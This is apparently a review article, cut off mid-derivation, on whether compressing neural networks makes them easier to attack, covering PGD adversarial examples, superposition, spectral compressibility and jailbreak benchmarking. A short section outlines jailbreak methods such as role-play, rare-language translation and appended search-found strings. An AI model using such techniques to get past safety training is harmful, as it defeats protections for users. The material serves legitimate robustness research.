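# Neural network compression and vulnerability to adversarial attacks and jailbreaks

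## How networks are compressed and how they are attacked

Neural network compression techniques make a network smaller or reduce the computation it needs, while keeping most of its accuracy. An adversarial attack is an input designed to make a network fail, such as a photograph with faint changes that a classifier mislabels, or a prompt that gets a chatbot to answer a request it would normally refuse. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether compression makes such attacks easier or harder, partly because they measure different things under the same name.

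A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer multiplies the list of numbers it receives by a grid of numbers called the weight matrix, then applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The weights make up nearly all of the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A layer's width is the number of units in it, which is also the dimension of its representation. For example, a layer of width 512 turns every input into 512 numbers, called its activations.

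Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models*, put the weights of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at roughly 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which is more than an 80-gigabyte data-centre processor can hold. At 4 bits per weight, the model's weights would take 35 gigabytes. Compression pressure is any demand that a network do its task with fewer parameters, bits or dimensions than it would otherwise use, whether by shrinking a finished network or by building a narrow one from the start.

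### Making a network smaller

Quantization stores weights, and sometimes activations, at lower numerical precision. The simplest rule is round-to-nearest, which Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts*, write for a weight w and a budget of b bits as

q = clip(round(w/s) + z, 0, 2^b − 1), ŵ = s(q − z).

Here s is the scale, the spacing between neighbouring values that the format can express; z is the code for zero; q is the stored whole number; and ŵ is the weight the network will use. With 4 bits there are sixteen codes, 0 to 15. If s = 0.1 and z = 8, a weight of 0.234 becomes 2.34 after division, rounds to 2, and is stored as code 10, which converts back to 0.2. A weight of 0.04 becomes zero. A weight of 0.93 would need code 17, so it is clipped to 15 and converts back to 0.7, a much larger error than rounding alone would cause. To limit such errors, engineers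 split each row of the matrix into small groups and give each group its own scale.

Engineers can quantize a network after training or simulate the rounding during training, and simulating it usually preserves more accuracy. When they quantize afterwards, they commonly pass sample text through the network and choose the codes that best preserve each layer's outputs for that text. However, matching those outputs more closely can make the model worse. Zhao and colleagues made 560 changes to the weight matrices of a small Llama model at 3 bits, all of which brought a layer's outputs closer to the original on the sample text, but 413 of them made the model worse at predicting other text from the same source. One reason is that if an input channel stays near zero throughout the sample, errors in its weights barely affect the layer's outputs. Those errors matter once a new input activates the channel,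 and an attacker's inputs are rarely like the sample.

Pruning sets weights to zero or removes them. Unstructured pruning deletes individual weights, often the smallest, anywhere in the network. Chen and colleagues cite SparseGPT, which prunes a language model in one pass and can zero more than half of its weights without retraining. Because the zeros are scattered irregularly, ordinary processors gain little speed from them. Structured pruning removes whole units, such as neurons, the filters of an image network, attention heads or entire layers. This leaves a smaller dense network that runs faster on common hardware, but it removes some useful weights along with the redundant ones. *PQuantML* (2026) describes a compromise called N:M pruning, which drops N weights from every consecutive group of M.

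Low-rank factorization replaces an m × n weight matrix W with the product of two thin matrices, A of size m × r and B of size r × n, where r is much smaller than m or n. The parameter count falls from mn to r(m + n). For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with r = 256, it falls from 16.8 million to 2.1 million. The layer can then respond to only 256 independent directions of its input.

Distillation trains a student network, usually smaller, to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. In the standard version, which *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) summarizes, the student matches the teacher's softened outputs, meaning its graded probabilities over all the answers instead of the top answer alone. If the teacher is a commercial language model with closed internals, the student may only be able to imitate the teacher's written replies. Unlike pruning and quantization, which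 start from the original weights, distillation produces a different set. It also constrains the student only on the inputs in the training data, so the student may or may not inherit the teacher's resistance to attack.

### Attacks on image classifiers

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong, although the correct answer stays the same. For example, a classifier may label a picture "dog" when a person still sees a cat. Researchers define "slightly" by choosing a way to measure distance and a limit, ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε, while the ℓ2 norm limits the straight-line distance between the two images. A common choice is an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 steps out of 256, which leaves the two pictures looking alike. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and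 Wagner, 2018) uses this limit for several tests on small colour photographs.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which in its usual form requires access to the network's weights. It relies on the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is, and on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives for every pixel the direction that makes the output worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

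x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x^t, y)) ),

where x^t is the image after t steps, y its true label, θ the weights and α the step size. The sign function keeps only "up" or "down" for each pixel, and Π pulls back any pixel that has strayed past the limit. (The procedure climbs the loss, despite its name.) An attacker repeats the step dozens or thousands of times, often from several random starting points.

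Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a given attack of a given size. The number means little unless the attack and its size are both reported. Even then, it is only an upper estimate of robustness, since a better attack may cause errors that this one did not.

The best-known defence is adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues look instead for weights that make the *worst* loss within the limit small:

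min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

They approximate the inner maximum by running PGD on each training image, then update the weights on the attacked image. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, their network kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks. Athalye and colleagues independently attacked the same defence and measured 47% accuracy.

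The Lipschitz constant, a more theoretical measure, is the largest ratio of output change to input change that a function allows. If a classifier's constant is 5 and an attacker can change the input by at most 0.1, no class score can change by more than 0.5, so a class that leads by more than 1 keeps its lead. A small constant therefore guarantees resistance, but a large one doesn't establish whether a network is vulnerable, because the function may be steep only far from any real image. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) points out that computing the exact constant is intractable even for very simple networks, and that theorists mostly work with upper bounds that may be loose.

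Gradient masking can make a network appear robust in experiments because the attack cannot obtain useful gradients. The network still has weak spots, but PGD fails to find them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one leading conference in 2018 and found that seven depended on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. One of their methods ran the network unchanged in the forward direction but, when computing how to change the input, replaced any step without a usable gradient with a smooth approximation.

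Quantization is a likely cause of gradient masking. Rounding only the weights leaves the gradient with respect to the input usable, but rounding the activations as well makes the network a step function, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) cites work on binarized networks, which use one bit per value, whose advantage over full-precision networks was sometimes only apparent. Signs of masking include a one-step attack beating a many-step attack, an attack without gradients beating one that uses them, and an attack with no size limit failing on some images. But *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a constructed case in which a defence passes the usual checklist of five signs even though its robustness comes from masking. A report that a quantized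 network withstood PGD is therefore weak evidence of robustness by itself.

### Jailbreaks

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with such a request anyway. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in role-play, some translate it into a rare language or encode it, and some append a string of odd characters found by a search program.

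Attacks on language models differ from altered photographs in several ways, which Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set out in *Position*, a critique of research on attacking language models. Text is discrete, so a word can't be changed by 0.031 as a pixel value can. Gradient methods therefore work poorly on prompts, and attacks written by people still uncovered worse failures than automated search did. Text attacks also have no natural size limit. For images, the limit is a proxy for "still the same picture", because turning the cat into an actual dog would change the right answer too. A harmful reply is unacceptable whatever the prompt was, so any prompt counts as a fair attack. Harm, unlike a wrong label, has no formal definition, so a person or a program has to judge each reply.

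The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model produces the output the attacker wanted. It depends heavily on the judge, the method used to decide whether an attempt succeeded. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested translation into rare languages as an attack on three small models. The success rate was 96.0% when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when another language model scored how specific and convincing the replies were. Many of the replies counted as successes only translated the request back into English. The choice of judge is very important when testing compressed models, because a model that produces incoherent text after aggressive pruning also stops producing stock refusal phrases, and a keyword judge would count its replies as successful jailbreaks.

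Attack success rates also depend on the number of attempts. Some studies count an attack on a request as successful if any of K attempts works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues note that for p = 0.01, this rises from 1% with one attempt to about 60% with ninety. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same underlying quantity and measure it validly. Comparing a model before and after compression therefore requires at least the same requests, the same number of attempts and a judge that handles both models' replies equally well.

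### The score without an attack

A classifier that outputs "cat" for every picture has a Lipschitz constant of zero, and no attack can change its answer, but on ten equally common classes it is right only a tenth of the time. Robust accuracy should be reported with clean accuracy, the score on unaltered inputs, because it cannot exceed clean accuracy and tends to fall with it. Suppose pruning takes a network from 90% clean and 50% robust accuracy to 80% clean and 45% robust. Robust accuracy has dropped by five points, but the gap between the two scores has narrowed from 40 points to 35, and the attack turns about 44% of correct answers into wrong ones both before and after pruning. The pruned network is therefore a worse classifier without being clearly easier to attack.

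Tests of language models need the same care. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, by Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), gives a model each harmful request first plainly and then as a jailbreak, and reports the difference as a Resilience Gap. Across eight models, the rate of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Three of the eight gave fewer unsafe replies under attack, which may reflect real resistance or a failure to decode the disguised requests. Maple and colleagues observe that a system that does nothing is trivially safe, and a badly compressed model can approach that condition. It therefore helps to report ordinary ability as well, on more than one kind of task, since Chen and colleagues note that compression hurts factual accuracy and multi-step reasoning more than other skills.

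### Three questions and three positions

"Does compression make networks easier to attack?" runs together three questions that call for different experiments.

One question is whether a network trained at a small size is more vulnerable to attack than one trained at a large size. To test this, researchers train networks of several widths on the same data with the same training method and attack each of them. Mądry and colleagues found that networks need considerably more capacity to resist strong attacks than to classify clean images.

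Even if networks trained small are less robust, compressing a large trained network does not necessarily weaken it. The large network may need spare weights to *learn* a robust solution but be able to do without many of them afterwards. Measuring the effect of compression therefore requires comparing a network with its own pruned or quantized copy.

The remaining question is whether crowding inside a network creates weakness, whatever the network's size. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of crowding in a large model: Llama 3 8B uses a representation of 4,096 dimensions to select from more than 128,000 possible tokens, or pieces of text. The direct way to test this is to vary how much a layer must represent relative to its width. If crowding proves harmful, that might explain effects of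 size or compression, but it would not show that any particular pruning method increases crowding enough to matter.

There are three broad positions on how compression affects a network's vulnerability to attack. The first is that compression increases it, because a network with too little capacity either packs its features into overlapping directions (superposition) or comes to depend on a few dominant ones (compressibility), and an attacker can push along these directions. The second is that compression reduces it, because removing weights or precision also removes sensitivity that the task doesn't need. The third is that the effect depends on how demanding the task is relative to the network's capacity, so a cut that is harmless or even useful in a network with capacity to spare does damage in one already near its limit.

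## The case that crowded features interfere and can be attacked

A layer of width m can hold at most m mutually perpendicular directions. If it represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap, an arrangement researchers call superposition. Superposition is one reason to expect compression to make networks easier to attack, because a narrower layer that represents the same features must crowd them closer together.

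Features are properties of the input, such as "contains a wheel" or "is written in French", and the theory assumes that the network represents each one as a direction in its activations. When several features are present, their directions add up. If feature i has strength f_i and direction w_i, the layer's activations are

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d.

A later layer can read feature i by taking the dot product of h with w_i, which measures how far h extends in that direction. If all the directions have length 1, the reading is

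f_i + Σ_(j≠i) f_j (w_i · w_j).

The first term is the feature's true strength. The rest is interference, a spurious reading that other active features cause because their directions overlap with w_i. Features whose directions are orthogonal to w_i cause no interference because the dot product is zero.

### Why crowding is cheap on ordinary inputs

Most features are sparse, meaning that they are absent from most inputs. Few photographs contain a wheel, for example, and few sentences are in French. Sparse features rarely occur together, so a network can overlap them with little interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. The network stores them in opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂. It then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and reads the first feature as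 ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). This works whenever at most one feature is present. If both are present at equal strength, they cancel and both outputs are zero, as if neither were present.

Suppose two features share a dimension, and each is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the other. Both are present on one input in 400, and each of these collisions spoils both features. Giving the whole dimension to the first feature and always treating the second as absent would be wrong on one input in 20. Sharing the dimension therefore causes a tenth as much error on average.

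Three features can similarly share a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. When only one is active, its projections onto the other two directions are negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero and the network recovers all three values exactly. But when all three are active at the same strength, they cancel out, and the layer's activations are identical to those for an input with none of the features. No later computation can then tell the two inputs apart.

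With many features, some overlap is unavoidable however the network arranges them. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, Shi and colleagues cite a classical result, the Welch bound, by which at least one pair must overlap by

√( (d − m) / (m(d − 1)) )

or more. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, that comes to about 0.2.

An attacker can exploit many small overlaps together. If a feature's direction overlaps each of 99 others by 0.2, one of those others appearing at strength 0.1 moves the feature's reading by only 0.02. The network can learn to cancel errors of this size with a small negative bias, a constant added before the ReLU. But an attacker with the same budget, measured as straight-line distance, can change all 99 by about 0.01 each and choose the signs so that every change moves the reading in the same direction. The reading then moves by about 0.2, ten times as far. Ordinary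 inputs almost never contain 99 faint features with exactly the right signs, so training did not push the network to correct for them.

*A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, by Wilkinson and Anley, argues that training doesn't discourage interference between features that never occur together in the data, because those combinations cause no training errors. Wilkinson and Anley demonstrated this on handwritten digits, using a network with two branches that started from the same 128 units. One branch classified the image directly from those units, while the other first compressed them through a two-dimensional layer. The compressed branch was only slightly less accurate on ordinary images (94.34% against 95.81%), but in its two-dimensional layer the features for the digit 5 lay between those for 3 and those for 0.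 When Wilkinson and Anley added an image that strongly activates a "3" feature to one that strongly activates a "0" feature, the compressed branch classified the result as a 5 with high confidence. The direct branch gave no digit a high score, though 3 scored highest.

Everything before the narrow layer was the same for both branches, so the comparison isolates that layer's effect well. But a blend of a 3 and a 0 has no correct label, so it isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense, and a two-dimensional layer is an extreme case. Wilkinson and Anley don't claim that the result explains ordinary attacks.

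### Vulnerability in toy models

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experiment to link superposition with adversarial attacks. Its networks are trained to compress a list of sparse feature values into a narrower layer and then reconstruct the list through a ReLU. The experimenters defined the features themselves, so they could read the overlaps between them directly from the weights.

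Without superposition, the weights that produce the first output are (1, 0, 0, 0, …), so only the first input affects it. With superposition they are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is a small number, and an attacker can use all the small entries. To measure the effect, Elhage and colleagues let attacks change the input by up to a tenth of the average input's length. Gradient attacks worked poorly because, on very sparse inputs, the ReLUs output zero about 99% of the time, which masks the gradients. They therefore calculated the best attack on each feature from the weights and used whichever did the most damage. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. More training data may not reduce the vulnerability, because on sparse data overlapping the features can be the best solution even with unlimited examples.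 Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much of practical networks' vulnerability comes from superposition, since there are good explanations of adversarial examples that don't involve it.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, ran a larger version of the experiment with a more conventional attack. They trained 30 networks to reconstruct 100 features from 20 dimensions, varying how often each feature was present from every input down to one input in ten. When features were present less often, the networks packed more of them into the 20 dimensions. They then attacked each network by adding a little noise and taking one gradient step, again limiting the change to a tenth of the input's length.

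Vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension, but it dipped when the features arranged themselves in opposite pairs, as in the two-feature example above. Gorton and Lewis do not explain the dip, but they suspect that some arrangements are safer than others at the same level of crowding. Opposite pairs may be safer because each feature has only one neighbour that interferes with it, so an attacker cannot add up many small overlaps. Elhage and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.99 between crowding and vulnerability, but that figure applies only to the calculated attacks they used.

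One weakness of the design is that making features sparser changes the test inputs as well as the network. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should weaken the effect they found, because when fewer features are active, an attack can pass through fewer ReLUs. They also point to networks trained on attacked inputs, which had less superposition and were less vulnerable at the same sparsity. However, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* reports that such training can also increase the number of features a network uses.

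A larger network also shows signs of unusual feature combinations under attack. Gorton and Lewis examined ResNet18, a standard image classifier, with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a layer's activations into many candidate features, few of which are active at once. In the last stage of ResNet18, ordinary images activated 126 candidate features on average. Attacking images with PGD raised the average to 351, while a one-step attack left it close to 126. This fits the idea that strong attacks work by activating many features together, but an autoencoder trained on ordinary activations might also need more candidate features to describe any unfamiliar activation, regardless of why the attack succeeded.

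The number of features active at once also matters in theory. According to Shi and colleagues, for a single linear map to read every combination of up to k active features to a fixed accuracy, the layer's width must grow nearly as the square of k. A layer wide enough for the few features active in an ordinary input may be much too narrow for the number an attacker can activate.

### The best attack on a crowded classifier

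Toy models that reconstruct their inputs differ from classifiers. To get closer to real classification, Stevinson and colleagues used an artificial task in which the correct answer can be computed for any input, including an attacked one. Each input is a list of numbers, each number counts as evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network maps the input x to a narrow layer, h = W_e x, and then computes the score of each class c as z_c = w_c · h, where w_c is the direction in which the network reads that class.

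Suppose the network currently answers j and an attacker wants it to answer k. The attacker needs to raise the margin

z_k − z_j = (w_k − w_j) · h.

A change δ to the input changes h by W_e δ, and therefore changes the margin by

(w_k − w_j)ᵀ W_e δ = g · δ, where g = W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j).

For a change of fixed length ε, the dot product g · δ is largest when δ points in the same direction as g. The best attack is thus

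δ = ε g / ‖g‖,

and it raises the margin by ε‖g‖. Each entry of g measures how far the direction of one input lines up with w_k − w_j. If the directions of all the classes are orthogonal, only the inputs for classes j and k have non-zero entries. If they overlap, inputs that are evidence for completely different classes become useful to the attacker.

A small example shows the difference. Take four classes with one input each, and two dimensions to hold them. The network gives the classes the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). For the input (0.6, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), the correct answer is class 1. The activations are

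h = (0.6 − 0.1, 0.4 − 0.1) = (0.5, 0.3),

so the four scores are 0.5, 0.3, −0.5 and −0.3, and the network answers 1, correctly.

To push it towards class 2, the attacker computes w₂ − w₁ = (−1, 1). Taking the dot product with each of the four directions gives g = (−1, 1, 1, −1). Moving every input by 0.07 in the indicated direction produces (0.53, 0.47, 0.17, 0.03). Class 1 still has the most evidence, so the right answer is unchanged. But the activations are now

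h = (0.53 − 0.17, 0.47 − 0.03) = (0.36, 0.44),

and the network answers 2. With four dimensions and four orthogonal directions, the scores would simply equal the inputs, and the network would still answer 1. In fact no attack could work on that network, because any change that made it answer 2 would also make 2 the right answer.

The four small changes contribute equally. Class 1 began with a lead of 0.20, and the changes to the first two inputs removed 0.14 of it, which wouldn't have been enough to erase the lead. The changes to the inputs for classes 3 and 4 removed another 0.14, although neither class was ever in contention.

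The attack also depends on how the classes are arranged, which can vary even when the number of classes and the number of dimensions stay the same. Stevinson and colleagues give an example with three classes in a plane, the first two at (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the third lies halfway between them, its input is useless for an attack from class 1 to class 2. If the third points along (1, −1) instead, its input is the most useful of the three.

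### Testing the prediction

Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks on the artificial task and attacked them with PGD, which doesn't use the formula. They then compared each successful attack with the predicted one by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two changes in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 in 10, and 0.92 with 90 in 30. For random changes it was about zero. Attacks that don't use exact gradients also resembled the predicted ones, though less closely. On the largest network, the similarity was 0.79 for an attack that estimates gradients from small trial changes and 0.55 for one that searches using only the output scores.

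An independent replication in 2026 found similarities of 1.00 in all three cases. The replicators let PGD run until it found the best attack it could, whereas they say the original experiment stopped as soon as the answer changed. As a stricter comparison, they also tested random changes that happened to fool the network. These had similarities of 0.64, 0.43 and 0.21 with the prediction, so in a very narrow network almost any successful attack has to resemble the best one. PGD's attacks still matched the prediction much more closely.

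However, this agreement is only weak evidence that superposition causes vulnerability. The formula holds for any linear network, crowded or not, and attacks that follow the network's gradient match it almost automatically. The replication confirmed this. With as many dimensions as classes, the attacks still matched the formula but failed to change the answer.

The evidence that crowding does harm comes from experiments that varied it. When the layer had one dimension per class, the trained directions became orthogonal, and Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts. They then increased the number of classes per dimension and measured robust accuracy against changes of length 0.2, a test the replication repeated.

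| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions, original | 2 dimensions, replication | 5 dimensions, original | 5 dimensions, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

Robust accuracy falls from top to bottom in every column, in both experiments. The sizes of the drops differ for at least two reasons. The replicators trained for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000, which they think made their two-dimensional networks more robust. In the five-dimensional case, they also used a stronger attack, with random starting points and five restarts. The original paper describes this attack, but its released code did not include it.

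Going down a column adds classes as well as crowding, and a task with more classes is harder because more wrong classes can outscore the right one. Comparing across columns helps separate the two effects. The network with eight classes in two dimensions had a robust accuracy of 11.1%, while the one with ten classes in five dimensions had 87.2% (18.7% and 70.5% in the replication). With roughly the same number of classes, the narrower network was far easier to attack. This comparison matters most for compression because the layer shrinks while the task stays nearly as large.

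Stevinson and colleagues also read the table as showing that a larger network is more robust at equal crowding. This claim is weaker, because the table's first row shows the opposite. In the replication, the larger network was clearly more robust only at four classes per dimension. The two networks were equally robust at three, and the larger one was less robust at one and two.

### Why attacks transfer

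An attack made for one network often works on another, so an attacker can practise on a copy. Superposition may explain why. The formula for the best attack depends only on the lengths of the feature directions and the angles between them, so rotating all the directions together doesn't change the attack. Two networks whose feature directions differ only by a rotation are therefore vulnerable to the same attacks.

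Stevinson and colleagues tested this by controlling which features appeared together in the training data. With independent features, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When features tended to appear in pairs, 33% transferred. When each class tended to appear with its neighbours in a fixed circular order, this led the networks to almost the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. The trend was the same in the replication, with somewhat different numbers.

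Stevinson and colleagues proposed that features which often appear together move apart to avoid interfering, and in their paired setting the partners ended up at right angles. But in the replication, this happened only when the layer had spare room. When the layer was narrow, the partners moved closer together as the link between them grew stronger, until they shared one direction. Elhage and colleagues had seen a similar collapse in their toy models, where a network short of space stored the sum of two correlated features and discarded the difference.

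Unlike interference, the collapse of two features into one leaves the network unable to tell them apart even on clean inputs, so it loses ordinary accuracy. A network short of space may therefore respond partly by becoming worse at its task.

### Vision transformers

The same mechanism is harder to isolate in a real image classifier, where many layers lie between the pixels and the final scores. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which apply the architecture of language models to patches of an image, with a narrow bottleneck layer just before the classification layer. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the bottleneck had 2 to 10 dimensions. They measured how much each attack changed each class's score, and compared this with how closely that class's direction aligned with the difference between the target and original classes' directions. They excluded the target and original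 classes because including them would have guaranteed a correlation.

The average correlation fell from 0.89 with two dimensions to 0.16 with ten. For example, an attack that made the model classify a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as expected from the overlaps. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.61 as the bottleneck shrank from 100 dimensions to 20.

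Features can also become crowded without an explicit bottleneck. Weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, tends to make a network use fewer of its dimensions. When Stevinson and colleagues strengthened weight decay in a transformer with 384 dimensions, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in its activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between feature overlaps and attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

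These results show that interference predicts the shape of attacks, but not that it makes them succeed. Part of the correlation may also come from geometry, because a class's score depends on the image only through the activations in the bottleneck, and a successful attack has few ways to change those activations if the bottleneck has only two dimensions. The same effect appeared on a small scale in the replication, where random successful attacks resembled the predicted attack much more in 2 dimensions than in 30.

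A more direct test is to measure how often attacks succeed as the bottleneck tightens. Stevinson and colleagues report this for CIFAR-10, using PGD attacks that can change each pixel value by at most 2/255. The last column below is the drop in accuracy divided by the clean accuracy, which is the share of correct answers that the attack overturned.

| Dimensions for ten classes | Average overlap between classes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers overturned |
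|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 85% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 85% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 84% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 80% |

The overlap between classes grew fivefold, yet accuracy under attack fell by barely two points, and the share of overturned answers fell slightly. Even with ten dimensions for ten classes, where the toy network was immune, the attack overturned most of the transformer's correct answers. Something other than crowding among the final classes must make the transformer vulnerable there. It could be crowding in earlier layers, which this experiment didn't measure, or something unrelated to superposition. This attack also defeated nearly all the networks, so a weaker one might reveal differences between them.

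Stevinson and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the nearly constant accuracy under attack. They also tested the networks on images with blur, noise and other ordinary damage. As the bottleneck tightened, accuracy on these images fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, in step with accuracy on clean images. They argue that if attacks succeeded merely because a smaller network is worse at everything, accuracy under attack should have fallen in the same way. This is a fair argument against blaming a general loss of capacity, but the tighter bottleneck also increased interference, and accuracy under attack hardly changed in response to that either.

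The correlations might also come from poor clean accuracy, which fell to 58.7% at the tightest bottleneck in the runs where Stevinson and colleagues measured overlap. A network that often confuses cats with dogs might show a link between overlap and attacks for that reason alone. To check, they repeated the experiment with ResNet-50, a different kind of image classifier, whose clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 94.5% and 97.2%. The correlation still rose from 0.33 to 0.80 as the bottleneck tightened. This is convincing evidence that poor accuracy doesn't explain the link between overlap and the shape of the attacks. But they report no accuracy under attack for these networks, so we don't know whether the tighter ones were easier to fool.

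### How far the argument reaches

Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but explicitly don't claim that it is necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change to the input, and in a network with plenty of capacity that may be something other than superposition. Shi and colleagues similarly conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that nobody has established how common the mechanism is in deep networks generally. The experiment still needed is to change the amount of superposition in a large network without changing anything else, and Gorton and Lewis say they know of no way to do that.

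A larger network is not necessarily less crowded, because crowding depends on the number of features per dimension, and a larger language model may use its extra dimensions to represent more of the rare facts and phrases in its training text. Stevinson and colleagues expect superposition to persist in the largest models for this reason. If they are right, comparing a small model with a large one is a poor test of the theory unless the experimenter also knows how many features each one represents.

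The theory applies more directly to some kinds of compression than to others. Building a narrower network, removing whole units, and factorizing a weight matrix into thin ones all reduce the available dimensions, so features must overlap more unless the network drops or merges some of them. Quantizing weights or deleting scattered individual weights doesn't change the width of any layer, so it could increase interference only by shifting the directions of the features. None of these experiments compressed a trained network to see whether that happens.

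## The case that compressible networks depend on a few sensitive directions

Besides crowding features, compression could make a network easier to attack by causing a layer to stretch some directions of its input much more than others. An attacker can then put the whole change to the input into the most stretched direction. Barsbey and colleagues argue that making a network easy to compress tends to produce this imbalance, because engineers can remove rows from a weight matrix, or replace it with two thin ones, without losing much accuracy only when a few parts of the matrix dominate the rest.

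Every weight matrix maps some set of perpendicular input directions to perpendicular output directions, and its singular values are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks each one. The largest singular value, called the spectral norm, is the most the layer's weights can stretch any change to its input. The Frobenius norm, which measures the matrix's overall size, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, or equivalently of the squared singular values.

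Suppose two 4 × 4 matrices both have a Frobenius norm of 2. The balanced one has four singular values of 1, while the unbalanced one has a singular value of 1.9 and three of about 0.36. If an input of length 1 lies equally along all four singular directions, both matrices produce an output of length 1. An attacker who adds a change of length 0.1 to the input changes the balanced matrix's output by 0.1, whatever the direction. The same attacker can change the unbalanced matrix's output by 0.19 by choosing the direction with the largest singular value, so later layers receive nearly twice as large a disturbance relative to the original signal.

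The unbalanced matrix is also much easier to compress. Keeping only its largest singular value preserves 90% of the sum of squares, compared with 25% for the balanced matrix.

### From compressibility to a bound

Barsbey and colleagues call a list of numbers θ (q, k, ε)-compressible if

‖θ − θ_k‖_q / ‖θ‖_q ≤ ε,

where θ_k keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. The letter q selects the norm. With q = 1, ε is the share of the total magnitude that is lost by keeping only k entries. If the list contains a matrix's singular values, this measures spectral compressibility, which makes low-rank factorization cheap. If it contains the size of each row, it measures neuron compressibility, which makes it cheap to remove whole neurons or filters. A further number, the spread β, describes how unequal the k dominant entries are: the smallest of them is (1 − β) times the largest.

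For an h × h matrix W whose singular values lose exactly a share ε when only k are kept, the spectral form of their theorem is

‖W‖₂ ≤ [(1 − ε)/(1 − β)] · (√h/k) · ‖W‖_F.

The left side is the spectral norm. On the right, ‖W‖_F accounts for scale, since doubling every weight doubles the stretching without changing the compressibility. The bound rises when fewer values dominate (smaller k), hold more of the total (smaller ε), or are more unequal (larger β). The factor √h comes from the layer's width.

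The proof is short. Each of the k dominant singular values is at least (1 − β) times the largest one, σ₁, so they add up to at least k(1 − β)σ₁. They also make up a share 1 − ε of the sum of all the singular values, so σ₁ is at most (1 − ε)/(k(1 − β)) times that sum. The sum of h numbers is at most √h times the square root of their summed squares, and for the singular values that square root is ‖W‖_F.

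For the balanced matrix with k = 4, ε and β are zero and the bound is exactly 1. For the unbalanced matrix with k = 1, ε is about 0.36 and the bound is about 2.55, above the true value of 1.9.

A similar bound covers attacks that limit the change to each pixel. If every pixel moves by 0.01 in whichever direction raises a neuron's input, that input rises by 0.01 times the sum of the neuron's absolute weights. The row of weights with the largest sum sets the worst case, so the bound rises when a few rows dominate. The bound falls when each row concentrates its weight in a few entries, which suggests that scattered zeros may help. In the experiments, a penalty on individual weights offset the harm from dominant rows but not from dominant singular values.

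Barsbey and colleagues bound a whole network by multiplying the bounds for its layers. They then correct for how well the layers line up, because the direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer shrinks almost to zero.

### Does a higher bound mean a weaker network?

A rising upper bound doesn't prove that a network is becoming more vulnerable, because the true sensitivity could stay the same underneath it. Barsbey and colleagues therefore also derive a lower bound:

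√((1 − hε²)/k) · ‖W‖_F ≤ ‖W‖₂.

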